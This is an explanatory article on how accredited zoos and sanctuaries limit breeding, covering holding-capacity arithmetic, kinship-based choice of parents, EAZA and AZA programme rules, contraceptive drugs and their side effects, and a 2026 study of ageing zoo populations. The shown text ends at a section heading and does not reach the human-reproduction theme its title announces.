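# Breeding control, contraception and culling in zoos and animal sanctuaries, and what they imply for human reproduction under a caretaking AI

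## Why zoos limit breeding and how they choose which animals breed

Zoo curators and vets decide which animals mate, which receive contraceptives or live apart from the other sex, and, in some countries, which healthy animals to kill. They do this mainly because enclosures hold only so many animals and because a small population that descends from a few wild ancestors loses genetic variety quickly unless someone chooses the parents with care. Animal sanctuaries, which take in animals that people have abandoned, mistreated or no longer use, also have limited space and commonly allow no breeding.

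An accredited zoo is one that a professional association has inspected and found to meet its standards of care. In Europe that association is the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria (EAZA), and in North America it is the Association of Zoos and Aquariums (AZA). AZA had accredited 254 institutions in 12 countries by 2026, according to the trade news site blooloop (2026).

Accredited zoos mostly have to breed their own animals. EAZA's Population Management Manual (June 2026 edition), which sets its members' rules on breeding and transfers, limits the taking of animals from the wild to two main cases: a defined conservation need, and animals that the authorities have confiscated or rescued and cannot put back. It allows some exceptions, mainly for fish and invertebrates that seldom breed in captivity. A zoo that wants to show giraffes in thirty years therefore depends on giraffes breeding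 in zoos now. Since one zoo rarely has room for enough of them, zoos pool their animals. In EAZA's *Animal populations for conservation*, staff explain that a single zoo may keep a few lions while the members together care for a lion population.

AZA launched its cooperative breeding programmes, the Species Survival Plans (SSPs), in the early 1980s (Jozef Keulartz, *Towards a Futureproof Zoo*, 2023). EAZA followed in 1985 with its EEPs, now short for EAZA Ex situ Programmes ("ex situ" means outside the natural habitat). It had approved 499 of them by December 2025.

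Each programme relies on a studbook, which covers a species across many zoos. For each animal, the studbook keeper records the parents, the date and place of birth, each change of zoo or owner, any contraception, and the date and cause of death. EAZA wants the record to include stillbirths and to go back to the wild-caught founders. Without the studbook, staff could not estimate how many animals will die next year or tell which ones are cousins. They enter the data into PMx, software that does the genetic and demographic calculations, but EAZA warns that the genetic results may be unreliable when less than 85% of the pedigree is known.

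A surplus animal is one that its zoo has no place for or that the breeding programme does not need. It may be young and healthy. In *No Room at the Zoo* (2018), the philosopher Heather Browning lists the usual sources: uncontrolled breeding (rare in accredited zoos), males of species in which one male mates with many females, animals whose relatives are already numerous, and animals too old to breed. She thinks some surplus is inevitable even in the best-run programme. EAZA also lists hybrids, bad luck in the number of births, and failed birth control, since even vasectomies sometimes fail. An animal may be surplus in only one of the two senses. For example, a genetically valuable calf may have nowhere to live, while an animal that no programme needs may have an excellent enclosure for decades.

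### The arithmetic of a full enclosure

Two quantities fix the number of births a zoo can accommodate: how many places it has and how long the animals live. Every animal occupies one place for the whole of its life. If a population has B births a year, and each animal lives L years on average, then once births and deaths balance the number of living animals is

N = B × L

Rearranging gives B = N / L, so the number of births a zoo has room for each year is its number of places divided by the average lifespan. L is life expectancy at birth, so infant deaths lower it.

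Suppose a zoo has 25 places for a hoofed species that lives 20 years on average. It has room for 25 / 20 = 1.25 births a year. Ten females that each give birth every second year produce five young a year, four times as many. Housing all of those young for their whole lives would take 5 × 20 = 100 places, not counting the young that the daughters would bear. For the zoo to stay within 25 places, each female can have only one calf every eight years on average.

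The longer the animals live, the fewer births the zoo can allow. If better food and veterinary care raise the average lifespan to 25 years, the same 25 places allow only one birth a year, a fifth fewer than before, and each female can have a calf only every ten years. If the zoo keeps producing 1.25 young a year, the herd will gradually grow to about 31 animals.

EAZA's population biologists find that more and more programmes have reached their holding capacity, the number of animals of a species that the available enclosures can house properly. Growth across the EEPs slowed over roughly the last fifteen years and then stopped. The COVID pandemic delayed new enclosures, while animal-disease rules and Brexit made it harder to move animals between countries.

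Programme staff use a more detailed version of the same calculation. PMx uses the ages at death in the studbook to estimate the chance that a male or female of a given age will die within the year. Adding up these chances for all the living animals gives the expected number of deaths. To keep the population the same size without imports or exports, staff plan for that many births, then calculate how many breeding pairs they need. For example, if they expect 12 deaths, the species bears one young at a time, and each pair allowed to breed has a 60% chance of producing young within the year, they need 20 pairs.

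That last probability is the weak point because it depends on age, health, whether the two animals tolerate each other, how long the female has gone without breeding, and whether the zoos cooperate. A programme can follow its plan exactly and still end the year with too many young. In species with very large clutches, such as some amphibians, a single spawning can fill every place.

### Ways to close the gap

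A zoo whose animals could produce five young a year and which can house 1.25 has a handful of options, and none comes free.

- Keepers can house males and females apart, but this takes extra enclosures, and females of some species become infertile if they go too long without breeding.
- Vets can give contraceptives or sterilise, but fertility does not always return after a supposedly reversible method, and the side effects vary from species to species.
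- Another zoo can take the animal, but, as Browning points out, the accredited zoos of a region draw on one pool of places, so transfers help only until all of them are full.
- Release to the wild suits few species, since captive-born animals survive badly without long training, and EAZA does not accept lack of space as a reason for it.
- The zoo can make more space, by building or by keeping fewer species, but at 3.75 excess births a year a second set of 25 places would fill in about seven years.
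- The zoo can cull, that is, kill healthy animals for population reasons, but some countries' laws forbid it and many people think it wrong.

Each of these has been tried or debated. ARTIS, the Amsterdam zoo, has gone from over 1,800 species in 1967 to around 500, and Keulartz cites this as a way to get larger enclosures. He also wants zoos to shift from elephants and big cats towards amphibians and invertebrates, which need less room. The zoo biologist Donald Lindburg proposed in 1991 that zoos jointly fund large holding facilities for surplus animals. Browning objects that the money would come out of the budgets for other animals' care. EAZA is stricter than Browning on transfers and rules out routinely sending surplus animals outside its programmes. The animals might carry genes that the programme later needs, and their untracked descendants might re-enter it through a new member zoo.

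### Mean kinship and the choice of parents

A programme with room for only a few births has to choose which animals breed. Leaving the choice to chance would work badly, because a small population loses some genetic variants in every generation. This loss, called genetic drift, happens because each offspring inherits only half of each parent's gene copies and some animals have no offspring. In a closed population, the animals also become more closely related over time, and inbreeding tends to reduce fertility and survival.

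Programmes work against both effects with a measure called kinship. The kinship of two animals is the probability that a randomly drawn copy of a gene from one and a randomly drawn copy of the same gene from the other descend from a single copy in a common ancestor. It is 0 for unrelated animals and 0.25 for full siblings or a parent and its offspring. An animal's kinship with itself is 0.5 if its parents were unrelated, because two independent draws pick the same copy half the time.

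An animal's mean kinship is the average of its kinships with everyone in the managed population, itself included. A low value marks an animal with few relatives and therefore rare genes. Averaging the mean kinships of all the animals, and subtracting the result from one, gives the population's gene diversity:

gene diversity = 1 − average mean kinship

The figure is the share of the wild source population's genetic variation that the captive animals still carry.

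Take a population of four: three full siblings, A, B and C, whose parents are dead, and one unrelated animal, D.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The four mean kinships average 0.219, so gene diversity is about 0.78. Four unrelated animals would have reached 0.875.

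If sibling A died without offspring, gene diversity among the remaining three animals would still be about 0.78, a fall only in the third decimal place, but losing D that way would lower it to 0.67, because no other animal carries D's genes. A coordinator with room for one calf will therefore want D to be a parent, and will ask the zoos that hold the other siblings not to breed from them, however healthy and fertile they are. Another calf from one of those siblings would mostly add copies of genes that several animals already have, and would take a place that could have gone to a second calf of D's.

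EAZA's programmes also prefer to pair animals with similar mean kinships and avoid mating close relatives. If an animal with rare genes breeds with one whose genes are common, their calf carries both, and breeding from the calf spreads the common genes along with the rare ones. In the population of four, the two rules conflict. D's only possible mates are the siblings, so the coordinator has to accept an uneven match or bring in a new animal from outside. Real programmes routinely make such compromises, and weigh age, temperament, social group and transport costs along with genetics.

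An animal's mean kinship also changes as other animals are born or die. If two of the siblings die without offspring, the third is left with a mean kinship of 0.25, the same as D's. It is then one of the two most valuable animals in the programme, even if its managers did not want to breed it last year. EAZA gives this as a reason for caution with permanent sterilisation.

From the mid-1980s, the usual goal was a population large enough to keep 90% of the source population's gene diversity for 100 to 200 years. Under the standard formula of population genetics, a closed population keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/(2Ne) of its gene diversity each generation. Ne, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised randomly mating population that would lose diversity at the same rate. A species with a ten-year generation passes through ten generations in a century, so it needs an Ne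 of about 48 to start at full diversity and finish at 90%. A species with a two-year generation passes through fifty and needs an Ne of about 238. A 200-year goal would raise the first species' requirement to about 95. The actual number of animals usually has to be well above Ne, because some animals breed far more than others.

Few programmes have that many places. Keulartz reports that zoos cut the period from 200 years to 100 in the mid-1990s and that most programmes lack the space even for the shorter one. EAZA found in its reviews that many programmes were missing the target, and since 2018 it has set goals for each species instead of applying one default. But two thirds of the EEPs still serve as insurance populations, kept in case the wild ones collapse, and the calculations about genetic drift apply to them in full. A surplus animal in a good enclosure therefore takes a place that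 could have gone to an animal with rarer genes.

### Surplus males in herd species

In many hoofed animals, primates and carnivores, and in elephants, one male lives and mates with several females, but about half of the young are male. If the herd of 25 in the earlier example has 1.25 births a year, and the sexes live equally long, it will eventually hold 12 or 13 males. Socially, it needs only one adult male, perhaps with a few immature ones. The other males come into conflict with him as they mature, and in the wild they would leave.

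Limiting births does not correct the imbalance, and in a small herd chance can also skew the sex ratio. The herd has about six births in five years, and the chance that at least five of the six are male is about one in nine. A programme with only a few herds can easily end up after a few years with too many bulls and too few young cows to replace the old ones.

Zoos could move most males out early, but this would reduce the population's effective size and speed its loss of genetic diversity. A common approximation for the effective size of a population with M breeding males and F breeding females is 4MF / (M + F). Ten females with a single male give an effective size of about 3.6. If five males take turns with the same ten females, it rises to about 13. EAZA therefore advises coordinators to exchange breeding males often and to avoid removing too many young males before they have had a chance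 to breed. Zoos keep some of these young males in bachelor groups, which work for some species and give the males social practice, but can require more or stronger enclosures. Housing male elephants is expensive. In AZA's *July Elephant Strategy Update* (2026), Lisa New, who runs Dallas Zoo, lists space for a growing population, "especially males", among the needs of the African elephant programme.

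### Who decides, and how binding the decision is

In an EEP, a coordinator and a Species Committee make these decisions. The coordinator usually works at one of the participating zoos, which elect the committee from among their own representatives. Once a year, or more often for short-lived species, the coordinator recommends which animals should breed, which should not, and which should move to another zoo, and the committee approves the recommendations by simple majority. EAZA wants a recommendation for every individual, or for every group in species that live in groups, even if nothing is to change, partly so that zoos don't act on their own because they have heard nothing.

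A coordinator may recommend against breeding an animal because its genes are common, because places are short, or for both reasons. EAZA members must follow this recommendation under sections 3.13 and 4.2.7 of the manual. A zoo can argue for an alternative, but if the recommendation stands and the zoo ignores it, EAZA treats this as a serious violation of its procedures. The duty falls on whichever zoo holds the animal, even if another institution owns it. Offering extra space does not necessarily lift the ban, because the coordinator may want the new places for animals with rarer genes. A zoo also may not breed against the recommendation in the hope of sending the young to another continent.

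Zoos can prevent births by using contraception or separating the pair or group. Alternatively, they can breed and cull, which means letting animals breed and raise their young, then killing those for which there is no place. Before killing an animal, the zoo first checks with the coordinator that the programme has no use for it. If an animal is born by accident, the programme should try to find it a home, but EAZA does not guarantee one.

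EAZA warns coordinators against issuing non-breeding recommendations too easily. The absence of young can upset social groups, and females of several mammal species develop reproductive tract disease if they do not reproduce before a certain age. It may also be difficult to get an animal to breed again.

AZA divides the work in a similar way. According to Marissa Boland's *Updates to AZA's Animal Programs*, a studbook keeper maintains the records, and an SSP coordinator works with AZA's Population Management Center to draw up a Breeding and Transfer Plan. Under AZA's new framework, a species qualifies for an SSP only if at least 15 AZA institutions hold it, more of its animals come from breeding than from sources outside AZA, most of the population lives at member institutions, and AZA's advisory group for that kind of animal endorses the programme. AZA's *Animal Program Deadlines*, as it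 stood in January 2021, required a new plan every three years. EAZA's programmes normally produce a long-term plan every five years and update their breeding and transfer recommendations annually in between.

AZA's *2023 Accreditation Standards & Related Policies* (2023) also include a "Policy for Full Participation" in SSPs. Zoos have been slow to follow the programmes' breeding recommendations. According to New's figures, they fulfilled 3% of the 29 recommendations for African elephants in 2014 and 5% of 37 in 2017, but 65% in 2020 and 72% in 2023. For Asian elephants, the rate rose from 17% in 2014 to 62% in 2023. New credits a change of attitude, with most zoos now consulting the programme and putting the population ahead of their own preferences. The rates are an imperfect measure of compliance, because a pair of elephants may fail to conceive even when both zoo and coordinator want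 a calf, but a rise from 5% to 65% in three years is hard to explain by biology alone.

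## How contraception works in zoo animals and what it does to them

When a coordinator recommends against breeding an animal, its zoo has to prevent conception with hormone implants, vaccines or surgery, or by keeping the sexes apart. The coordinator may want young from the same animal a few years later, so the zoo also needs to know whether the animal's fertility will return, and how soon.

Most of the drugs interrupt the same chain of hormones. In mammals, the brain releases gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH), which prompts the pituitary gland to release luteinising hormone (LH) and follicle-stimulating hormone (FSH). These make the ovaries ripen eggs and the testes produce sperm and testosterone, and a surge of LH triggers ovulation. After mating, sperm have to get through the mucus of the cervix and bind to the egg's outer coat, and the embryo has to attach to the lining of the womb.

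### Progestin implants

Progestins are synthetic hormones that act like progesterone, the hormone that maintains pregnancy. They thicken the cervical mucus, interfere with the embryo's attachment to the uterus and prevent the surge of luteinizing hormone (LH) that triggers ovulation. According to *Characterization of Ovarian Steroid Patterns in Female African Lions* (Putman, Brown and colleagues, 2015), the most popular contraceptive in zoos for more than 25 years was melengestrol acetate (MGA), a progestin that vets place under the skin in a silicone implant. The ovaries may keep working during treatment. One lioness in the study still had waves of egg development while she had an MGA implant.

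Fertility can return quickly after a vet removes a contraceptive implant. Putman and colleagues cite three lionesses that were cycling and breeding again about 28 days after removal. Monkeys have done less well. EAZA summarises two studies by McDonald and colleagues, which compared females never given an MGA implant, females whose implants had been removed, and females whose implants were left in past the expiry date. In colobus monkeys, females were about as likely to reproduce after removal as those never treated, but stillbirths were more common after contraception than before it. In hamadryas baboons, the probability of reproducing reached 86% after 40 months and eventually 96% in untreated females, but levelled off at 63% after removal. In both species, the females with expired implants did worst, so leaving an expired implant in place may reduce an animal's chance of ever breeding.

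Zoos also use etonogestrel, the progestin in the human implant Implanon. *Retrospective Analysis of the Effectiveness and Reversibility of Long-Acting Contraception Etonogestrel* (Roubos, Louwerse and colleagues, 2021) covers 18 years of records for 52 female marmosets, small South American monkeys, in a Dutch research colony. Vets there cut up human implants and gave most females a quarter or a third of one. Among the 40 females with usable records, the researchers counted six failures in about 844 ovarian cycles and put the implant's effectiveness at 99.3%.

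That rate is per 28-day cycle. About 13 cycles fit into a year, so a female with an implant had roughly a 9% chance of conceiving within a year. Roubos and colleagues compare their figure with the "more than 99%" known from women, but doctors usually state the human figure per year, and the marmosets' yearly protection was much weaker. Lost implants may explain some of the failures, since marmosets can dislodge an implant while grooming and the researchers suspected that five females had lost theirs. Timing also matters, because marmosets ovulate again 10 to 20 days after giving birth. None of the 23 females implanted within four days of a birth conceived, but both females implanted on day 15 or 16 did.

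The colony's vets removed the implant from ten females and let six of them breed. Five conceived, and the sixth died 108 days after removal. Among 32 females examined after death, one had an abnormal reproductive tract. Twenty females gained about 7% in weight during their first year of treatment. The study had no untreated control group, so some of that gain may have been due to age.

### Deslorelin

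Suprelorin implants continuously release deslorelin, a synthetic version of GnRH about seven times as potent as the natural hormone. For the first days or weeks, the pituitary releases more LH and FSH. Then its GnRH receptors stop responding, its release of both hormones drops sharply, and the ovaries or testes shut down.

The early burst can cause the pregnancy that the zoo wants to prevent. *Long-term contraception in a small implant* (Fontaine, 2015) reviews the trials in domestic cats. Fontaine works for Virbac, which makes the implant. In two of the trials, 2 of 20 and 4 of 10 females came into heat shortly after treatment. Sexual behaviour increased in 8 of 10 males for about two weeks, and in another study sperm took six months to disappear completely from the four males tested. A newly treated male can therefore remain fertile for months. Vets can suppress the burst in females with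 a short course of another progestin, megestrol acetate. None of seven cats treated this way came into heat. Of two lionesses that Putman and colleagues studied, the one not given megestrol had a nine-day rise in oestrogen, and the one given it had no rise.

The length of the effect is hard to predict. In 19 of 20 female cats given the smaller of the two implants, heat returned after 16 to 37 months, about 22 on average. The twentieth cat's implant was still working when the study ended. Seven males recovered testosterone production after 15 to 25 months. Researchers tested few cats for a return to fertility, but all eight females that mated after the effect wore off had kittens.

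In lions, the delay is much longer. Between about 1990 and 1998, the North American lion programme stopped nearly all breeding except by newly imported animals, to free places and phase out hybrids and lions of unknown ancestry. After it lifted the ban, only 35% of females of reproductive age had young between 1999 and 2005, compared with 68% during the ban, when breeding was limited to the new founders. The programme asked for an investigation, and Putman and colleagues measured hormone residues in the dung of 28 lionesses at 17 zoos, sampling each three or four times a week for four months to three and a half years.

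Of the 22 females the researchers followed for normal ovarian function, 21 were cycling, so inactive ovaries did not explain the poor breeding. The researchers suspected housing, the animals' temperaments, and the loss of experienced keepers during the ban. Deslorelin was a separate problem because its contraceptive effect could last much longer than the labelled minimum of 6 or 12 months, depending on the version. Three lionesses took 42 to 54 months to start cycling again, and six that gave birth did so on average 52 months after their last treatment.

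Those averages cover only the females that had recovered. Twelve others had still not recovered an average of 62 months after treatment, so the typical delay must be longer than the roughly four years the averages suggest. AZA's contraception specialists told Putman and colleagues that about 40% of the lionesses recommended for breeding after deslorelin had produced cubs so far. Some of the shortfall probably has other causes, because lions were breeding badly in those years anyway. But a programme that planned on a year of contraception would have lost much of a lioness's reproductive life.

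### Vaccines, surgery and separation

Contraceptive vaccines use the immune system to block part of the reproductive process. One type contains proteins from the outer coat of pig eggs (porcine zona pellucida, or PZP). A vaccinated female makes antibodies that also bind to her own eggs and stop sperm from attaching. Massei (2023), in *Fertility Control for Wildlife*, reports that PZP works in many hoofed mammals, seals and bears, but not in rodents or wild pigs. Some formulations can reduce fertility for several years with one injection. In a trial with feral horses in the Danube Delta, 14.6% of vaccinated mares became pregnant in the year after the booster round, compared with 81.5% of untreated mares. This was despite 44% of the vaccinated mares missing their booster.

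PZP doesn't stop the ovaries, and in some species the females go through one infertile cycle after another. Massei lists longer breeding seasons, late births and disturbed social hierarchies among the possible effects, although other studies of deer and horses found no change in social behaviour. Vaccines against GnRH act earlier in the reproductive process. The animal's antibodies neutralise its own GnRH, which ends both the cycles and the mating behaviour. In a British trial with captive wild boar, 11 of 12 sows were still infertile four to six years after a single injection of a GnRH vaccine. In male white-tailed deer, the same type of vaccine deformed the antlers. Both PZP and GnRH vaccines can cause abscesses or lumps at the injection site in several species. Most of these data come from free-living animals or from trials meant for them, so a zoo that wants to vaccinate an antelope or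 a bear has to extrapolate.

A vasectomy cuts the tubes that carry sperm. The male keeps his hormones and continues to mate, and his partners continue to cycle. Surgeons can sometimes reconnect the tubes, but EAZA tells programmes not to count on it. Vasectomies also sometimes fail, and chimpanzee sanctuaries have found that some vasectomised males still father young. Castration and removal of the ovaries or womb are permanent. A zoo can freeze sperm, eggs or tissue beforehand, but vets know how to produce young from them in only a few species. The zoo therefore has to be sure it will not want the animal's genes later.

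Separating the sexes avoids drugs and surgery, but it does not suit every species. Single-sex groups of tamarins and marmosets can include only a few animals, and some aquarium fish become more aggressive in long-term single-sex groups, though EAZA's source for the claim about fish is one specialist's personal experience. Separation does not work for animals that reproduce without a mate, as some invertebrates do. Many amphibians and some other species breed only in response to a particular temperature, day length or rainfall. Keepers can withhold that cue, but very little is known about the long-term effects on the animals.

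### Collecting the records

Pharmaceutical companies developed most of these drugs for people, livestock or pets, and nobody has run standardised trials in most wild species. Zoos therefore learn from one another's treatment records. The AZA Reproductive Management Center and its European counterpart, the EAZA Reproductive Management Group, keep more than 50,000 of these records in a joint database. They use it to advise zoos on which drug to use, at what dose, how often to repeat it and how likely its effects are to wear off. Under section 4.2.8 of EAZA's manual, the European group is also responsible for finding gaps in knowledge, encouraging research to fill them, and promoting health checks during and after treatment.

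The database depends on what zoos send in. EAZA asks its members to record when they start and stop a treatment, and whether an implant was removed or left in to expire. It acknowledges that coordinators often don't know all the animals in their programme that are on contraception. There is much less information on birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish than on mammals. Vets also choose which animals get which drug, so a drug they reserve for older or sicker females will look worse than it is.

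Even so, the records have changed practice, as they did for lions. Because MGA causes uterine disease in cats, AZA's advisers used to recommend it for at most four years, with the implant removed after two to allow a pregnancy. From about 2005, zoos began to use deslorelin instead because it had no known adverse effects in cats. When it emerged that lionesses were slow to recover from deslorelin, the advisers began to recommend MGA again, but only for lionesses that have already had a successful pregnancy. A lioness should have another successful pregnancy between treatments and receive no more than two treatments. The advisers recommend that zoos still using deslorelin place the implant where a vet can find and remove it.

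### Uterine disease, with and without drugs

Progestins have their worst safety record in carnivores. In zoo cats, studies by Munson and colleagues linked the progestin MGA to endometrial hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb lining, and found more advanced lesions after more than four years of treatment. Vets also associate progestins with mammary tumours in cats. These findings do not establish that separating males from females is safe, because females that never breed develop uterine disease even without contraceptives.

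In *Factors Associated With Uterine Endometrial Hyperplasia and Pyometra in Wild Canids*, Asa, Bauman and colleagues (2014) studied captive wolves and foxes, and wrote that no earlier study had compared contraception with separating females from males. Pyometra is a pus-filled infection of the womb that can kill. They found a low association between uterine disease and the number of years in which a female had a litter, and took this as a sign that breeding might protect her. They also thought deslorelin could be one of the safer drugs, if vets use a progestin to suppress the early burst of hormones it causes and remove the implant when they want the animal to breed.

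In the same year, Penfold and colleagues gave a name to the loss of fertility in females that go too long without breeding, in *Use it or lose it* (2014). EAZA, drawing on their paper, reports this loss in females kept apart from males and in females living with sterile males. It summarizes the resulting advice as breeding females soon after they mature, and often, at intervals that suit the species.

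The likely reason is hormonal. A female in the wild spends much of her adult life pregnant or nursing, which in many species interrupts her cycles. A zoo female who never conceives may go through far more of them, each exposing her womb and ovaries to another rise and fall in sex hormones. The 2021 review *Understanding Reproductive Aging in Wildlife to Improve Animal Conservation* connects this prolonged exposure with early reproductive ageing in female elephants and cheetahs that had never given birth. If the explanation is right, a vasectomised mate or a PZP vaccine, which both allow cycles to continue, should do more damage over the years than a drug that stops them. This is a prediction, and EAZA says only that in some species repeated infertile cycles may be as risky as certain contraceptives.

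The most detailed figures come from white rhinoceroses. *The Effect of Long Non-Reproductive Periods on the Genital Health* describes 54 captive females, 48 southern and six northern, examined by ultrasound and by measuring hormones in their dung. Fifty-six percent had disease of the reproductive tract. The researchers considered 28% past breeding because of severe damage, in some cases 10 to 20 years early. Among females that had never given birth, older animals had more advanced lesions.

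A survey at one point in time can't rule out that the disease came first and prevented the pregnancies. But 76% of the females that had never given birth had never been mated either, so most were childless because of their management or a failure to mate, not because lesions kept them from conceiving. The increase with age also fits damage that builds up slowly. The case that going without pregnancy leads to the disease is therefore fairly strong in white rhinos, although nobody has run the experiment that would settle it, in which some young females breed early and comparable ones wait.

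The evidence is weaker for elephants. *Reproductive cessation and post-reproductive lifespan in Asian elephants and pre-industrial humans* cites earlier work that attributes the infertility of zoo elephants partly to repeated infertile cycles, but zoo elephants are also often obese, so the causes are hard to separate. In lions, by contrast, almost all the females that Putman and colleagues followed were still cycling after eight years of restricted breeding, and by 2013 the programme had 45 cubs, against a target of 30. The researchers did not examine the lionesses' wombs, so they could have missed some damage, but the population could clearly still breed. One of the 32 marmoset reproductive tracts was abnormal, which suggests that small monkeys may not be at much risk either, though most of those females had had several litters before treatment.

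### Reducing the harm

Defenders of contraception reply that most of these harms come from using the wrong drug, at too high a dose, for too long. The evidence partly supports them. Progestins suppressed the adrenal glands of domestic cats and dogs at much higher doses than zoos now use. MGA did its worst uterine damage after years of unbroken treatment. In the baboons and the colobus monkeys, removing implants on time gave better results than letting them expire. The AZA Reproductive Management Center now offers "lifetime reproductive planning" (listed on its *Reproductive Enhancement* page), which aims to establish a female's fertility early and maintain it.

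Removing an implant on time requires a vet visit and perhaps an anaesthetic, but letting females get pregnant between treatments produces young that need somewhere to live. In the herd of 25 places described earlier, each of the ten females can have a calf only every eight years. If a species needed a calf every four years to remain fertile, the ten females would produce 2.5 a year, and the zoo would have no room for half of them. A lioness treated under AZA's conditions for MGA will have at least one litter before her first implant and another before her second, and lions bear several cubs at a time. Careful contraception therefore reduces the surplus but doesn't eliminate it, at least in species whose females need to breed.

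The drugs also work better in some animals than in others, and contraception failed in the baboons at Nuremberg's zoo. EAZA notes that after breeding has been restricted for a long time, fewer of the animals allowed to breed do so, and their offspring may be less likely to survive. This makes the number of births even harder to plan.

### Whether animals lose something by not breeding

Even a perfectly safe contraceptive would keep an animal from having young, and some zoo biologists think this is a harm in itself. Marcus Clauss, a veterinary scientist, told the University of Zurich's news service in 2025 that adult animals that have no young miss out on one of their most basic evolutionary drives. EAZA takes a similar position in its manual, which asks coordinators to weigh welfare as well as genetics and numbers before they prevent breeding.

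Schiffmann, Schiffmann and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Solvable challenges, meaningful lives*, which Clauss co-authored. They think that for good welfare an animal needs challenges it can solve as well as protection from distress. Finding a mate, defending a nest and raising young are challenges that its species evolved to solve, and for some animals they fill a large part of life. So a zoo that prevents breeding should ask what the animal will do with that time.

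In several primate species, infants survive better when their mothers or other helpers have practice rearing young, so a group without births produces less capable parents later. EAZA also describes a study by De Vleeschouwer and colleagues (2003) of golden-headed lion tamarins, small monkeys that live in family groups. Contracepted groups became less stable once all their young were over a year old. Sexual and social contacts between the treated animals did not explain the difference, so the researchers attributed it to the absence of infants. An unstable group can drive out members, and in a zoo an expelled monkey has nowhere to go until keepers find it another enclosure.

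There is little evidence on whether a female who never has young is worse off for it. The results above concern groups and infants, and Schiffmann and colleagues themselves call reports on how limiting reproduction affects welfare "surprisingly sparse". They mainly infer harm from evolution, arguing that natural selection gave animals strong motives to breed and that frustrating strong motives usually lowers welfare. The last step is weak, because an animal can only be frustrated by a motive it currently has. A lioness on deslorelin may have no urge to mate, but she may still lose the interest and company that cubs would have brought, whether or not she misses them.

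The method therefore makes a difference. Deslorelin and the GnRH vaccine take away courtship and mating as well as birth and rearing. With a vasectomised male or a PZP vaccine, the animals still court and mate, but the females may cycle repeatedly without conceiving, which may damage the womb. Separating the sexes prevents mating and young, and also takes away the company of the other sex. Defenders of contraception mainly reply that it avoids this separation. Saint Louis Zoo's *Contraception Program* page lists among its purposes letting animals that should not breed with each other stay together in their social groups. Staying together may be worth more than the chance of young to animals that live in families, but it probably matters little to solitary animals that meet a mate for a few days a year.

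Stress hormone measurements have not shown that contracepted lions are in distress. Putman and colleagues found that levels of cortisol residues fell in all three lionesses they measured before and after deslorelin, and in one of two given MGA. Levels rose again in another lioness after vets removed her MGA implant. But cortisol is a poor guide to contentment. In marmosets, a drug similar to deslorelin lowered cortisol only in females that still had their ovaries, which suggests that the fall results from the loss of the ovarian cycle and is little evidence of how the animals feel. A better test would compare the behaviour of breeding and contracepted groups of the same species over several years, in enclosures of the same quality. The tamarin study comes closest, and it found a drawback for the group.

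## How fewer births have aged zoo populations

When zoos prevent births and better care keeps adults alive longer, their populations gradually age. Zoo biologists had discussed this for decades, but nobody had measured its full extent until *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos* (Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) analysed 774 mammal populations.

The researchers used Species360, a database in which more than 1,200 institutions record births, deaths and parentage. They treated all the animals of a species or subspecies in one region as one population, and included populations with at least 150 individuals on record between 1970 and 2023. This gave 361 populations in North America and 413 in Europe.

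### From animal records to age pyramids

A population pyramid is a chart of horizontal bars, one for each year of age, with the youngest animals at the bottom. The researchers drew one for each sex, population and year, which produced tens of thousands of charts. To compare them consistently, they used the method described in *A semi-automatic approach to study population dynamics based on population pyramids* (Hahn-Klimroth, Meireles and colleagues, 2025). The method divides each chart into five blocks, one for juveniles, three for adults and one for seniors, and calculates the average number of animals per year of age in each. It then compares each block with the one above it to assign the chart to one of eleven shapes.

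The juvenile block ends at the age when the species first breeds. The senior block begins when the yearly probability of breeding, among animals that have ever bred, has fallen to 75% of its peak. Seniors are past their best breeding years, but many can still have young.

A true pyramid has a broad base of juveniles, and a diamond is broadest among the adults. When births drop, the last large generation grows up with a smaller one behind it, so the widest part of the diamond moves up each year. A diamond means that births or imports have fallen, because longer lives alone cannot produce one. If births stayed steady and no animals came in from outside, each age group could be at most as large as the one below it, and very low mortality would produce a column.

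### Fifty years of ageing

In both regions, pyramids became rarer and diamonds more common. Meireles and colleagues found no sign that the trend was levelling off, apart from a brief recovery in North America between 2010 and 2015, which they tentatively connect with new management strategies there. Threatened species aged in much the same way as others. The table gives the share of populations with each trend. Every row except the top one excludes populations that had died out.

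| | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| No animals left by 2023 | 14% | 3% |
| Rising share of old animals | 40% | 63% |
| Falling share of juveniles | 29% | 47% |
| No juveniles left before 2023 | 15% | 6% |
| Falling share of breeding females | 49% | 68% |
| No breeding females left before 2023 | 15% | 7% |

The 49% and 68% are the percentages of populations in which the share of breeding females was falling, whether steeply or slightly. Some journalists misread them. The Sunday Guardian reported that the proportion of species with breeding females had fallen *to* 49% in North America and 69% in Europe, and Infobae's *Los zoológicos tienen demasiados animales viejos, señaló un estudio* (2026) said that breeding females had fallen *by* 49% and 68%.

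Ageing began earlier in North America, and more populations there had already run out of juveniles and breeding females. In Europe, more populations were still in the middle of the change, so the higher European percentages do not mean that Europe's animals are older. The programmes that the zoo associations rank as high priority did no better than the rest. The share of breeding females was falling in 76% of these programmes in North America and 79% in Europe.

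Longer lives explain part of this fall. The researchers counted a female as breeding if she was an adult who had ever had young or a senior who had young that year, then divided by the number of mature females. If females live longer, the total includes more seniors, and the share falls even if younger females breed as before. The diamonds and the populations with no juveniles are better evidence that zoos have cut births.

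Some ageing is also unavoidable in a full zoo. In 53% of the North American populations and 42% of the European ones, the share of juveniles had settled at about 14%. If a species matures at three and lives 20 years on average, a population of constant size can have at most 3 / 20 = 15% juveniles. Many of the broad pyramids of the 1970s belonged to growing populations, and they were bound to narrow once the enclosures filled. Meireles and colleagues accept that this explains some of the shift, but point out that the shift has gone on for fifty years.

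The records have flaws too. The birth dates of wild-born animals in the database are typically estimates made when the animals were imported, although Javier Almunia, president of the Iberian Association of Zoos and Aquariums, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The ageing of animals jeopardises the conservation objectives of zoos* that zoos know their animals' ages with absolute certainty. Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues also found animals listed as alive at extreme ages, often because zoos had forgotten to record their deaths or had lost track of them. The researchers ignored these animals when setting each species' maximum age, but any that remained in the yearly counts would make the population look older than it is.

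### Why an old, small population is fragile

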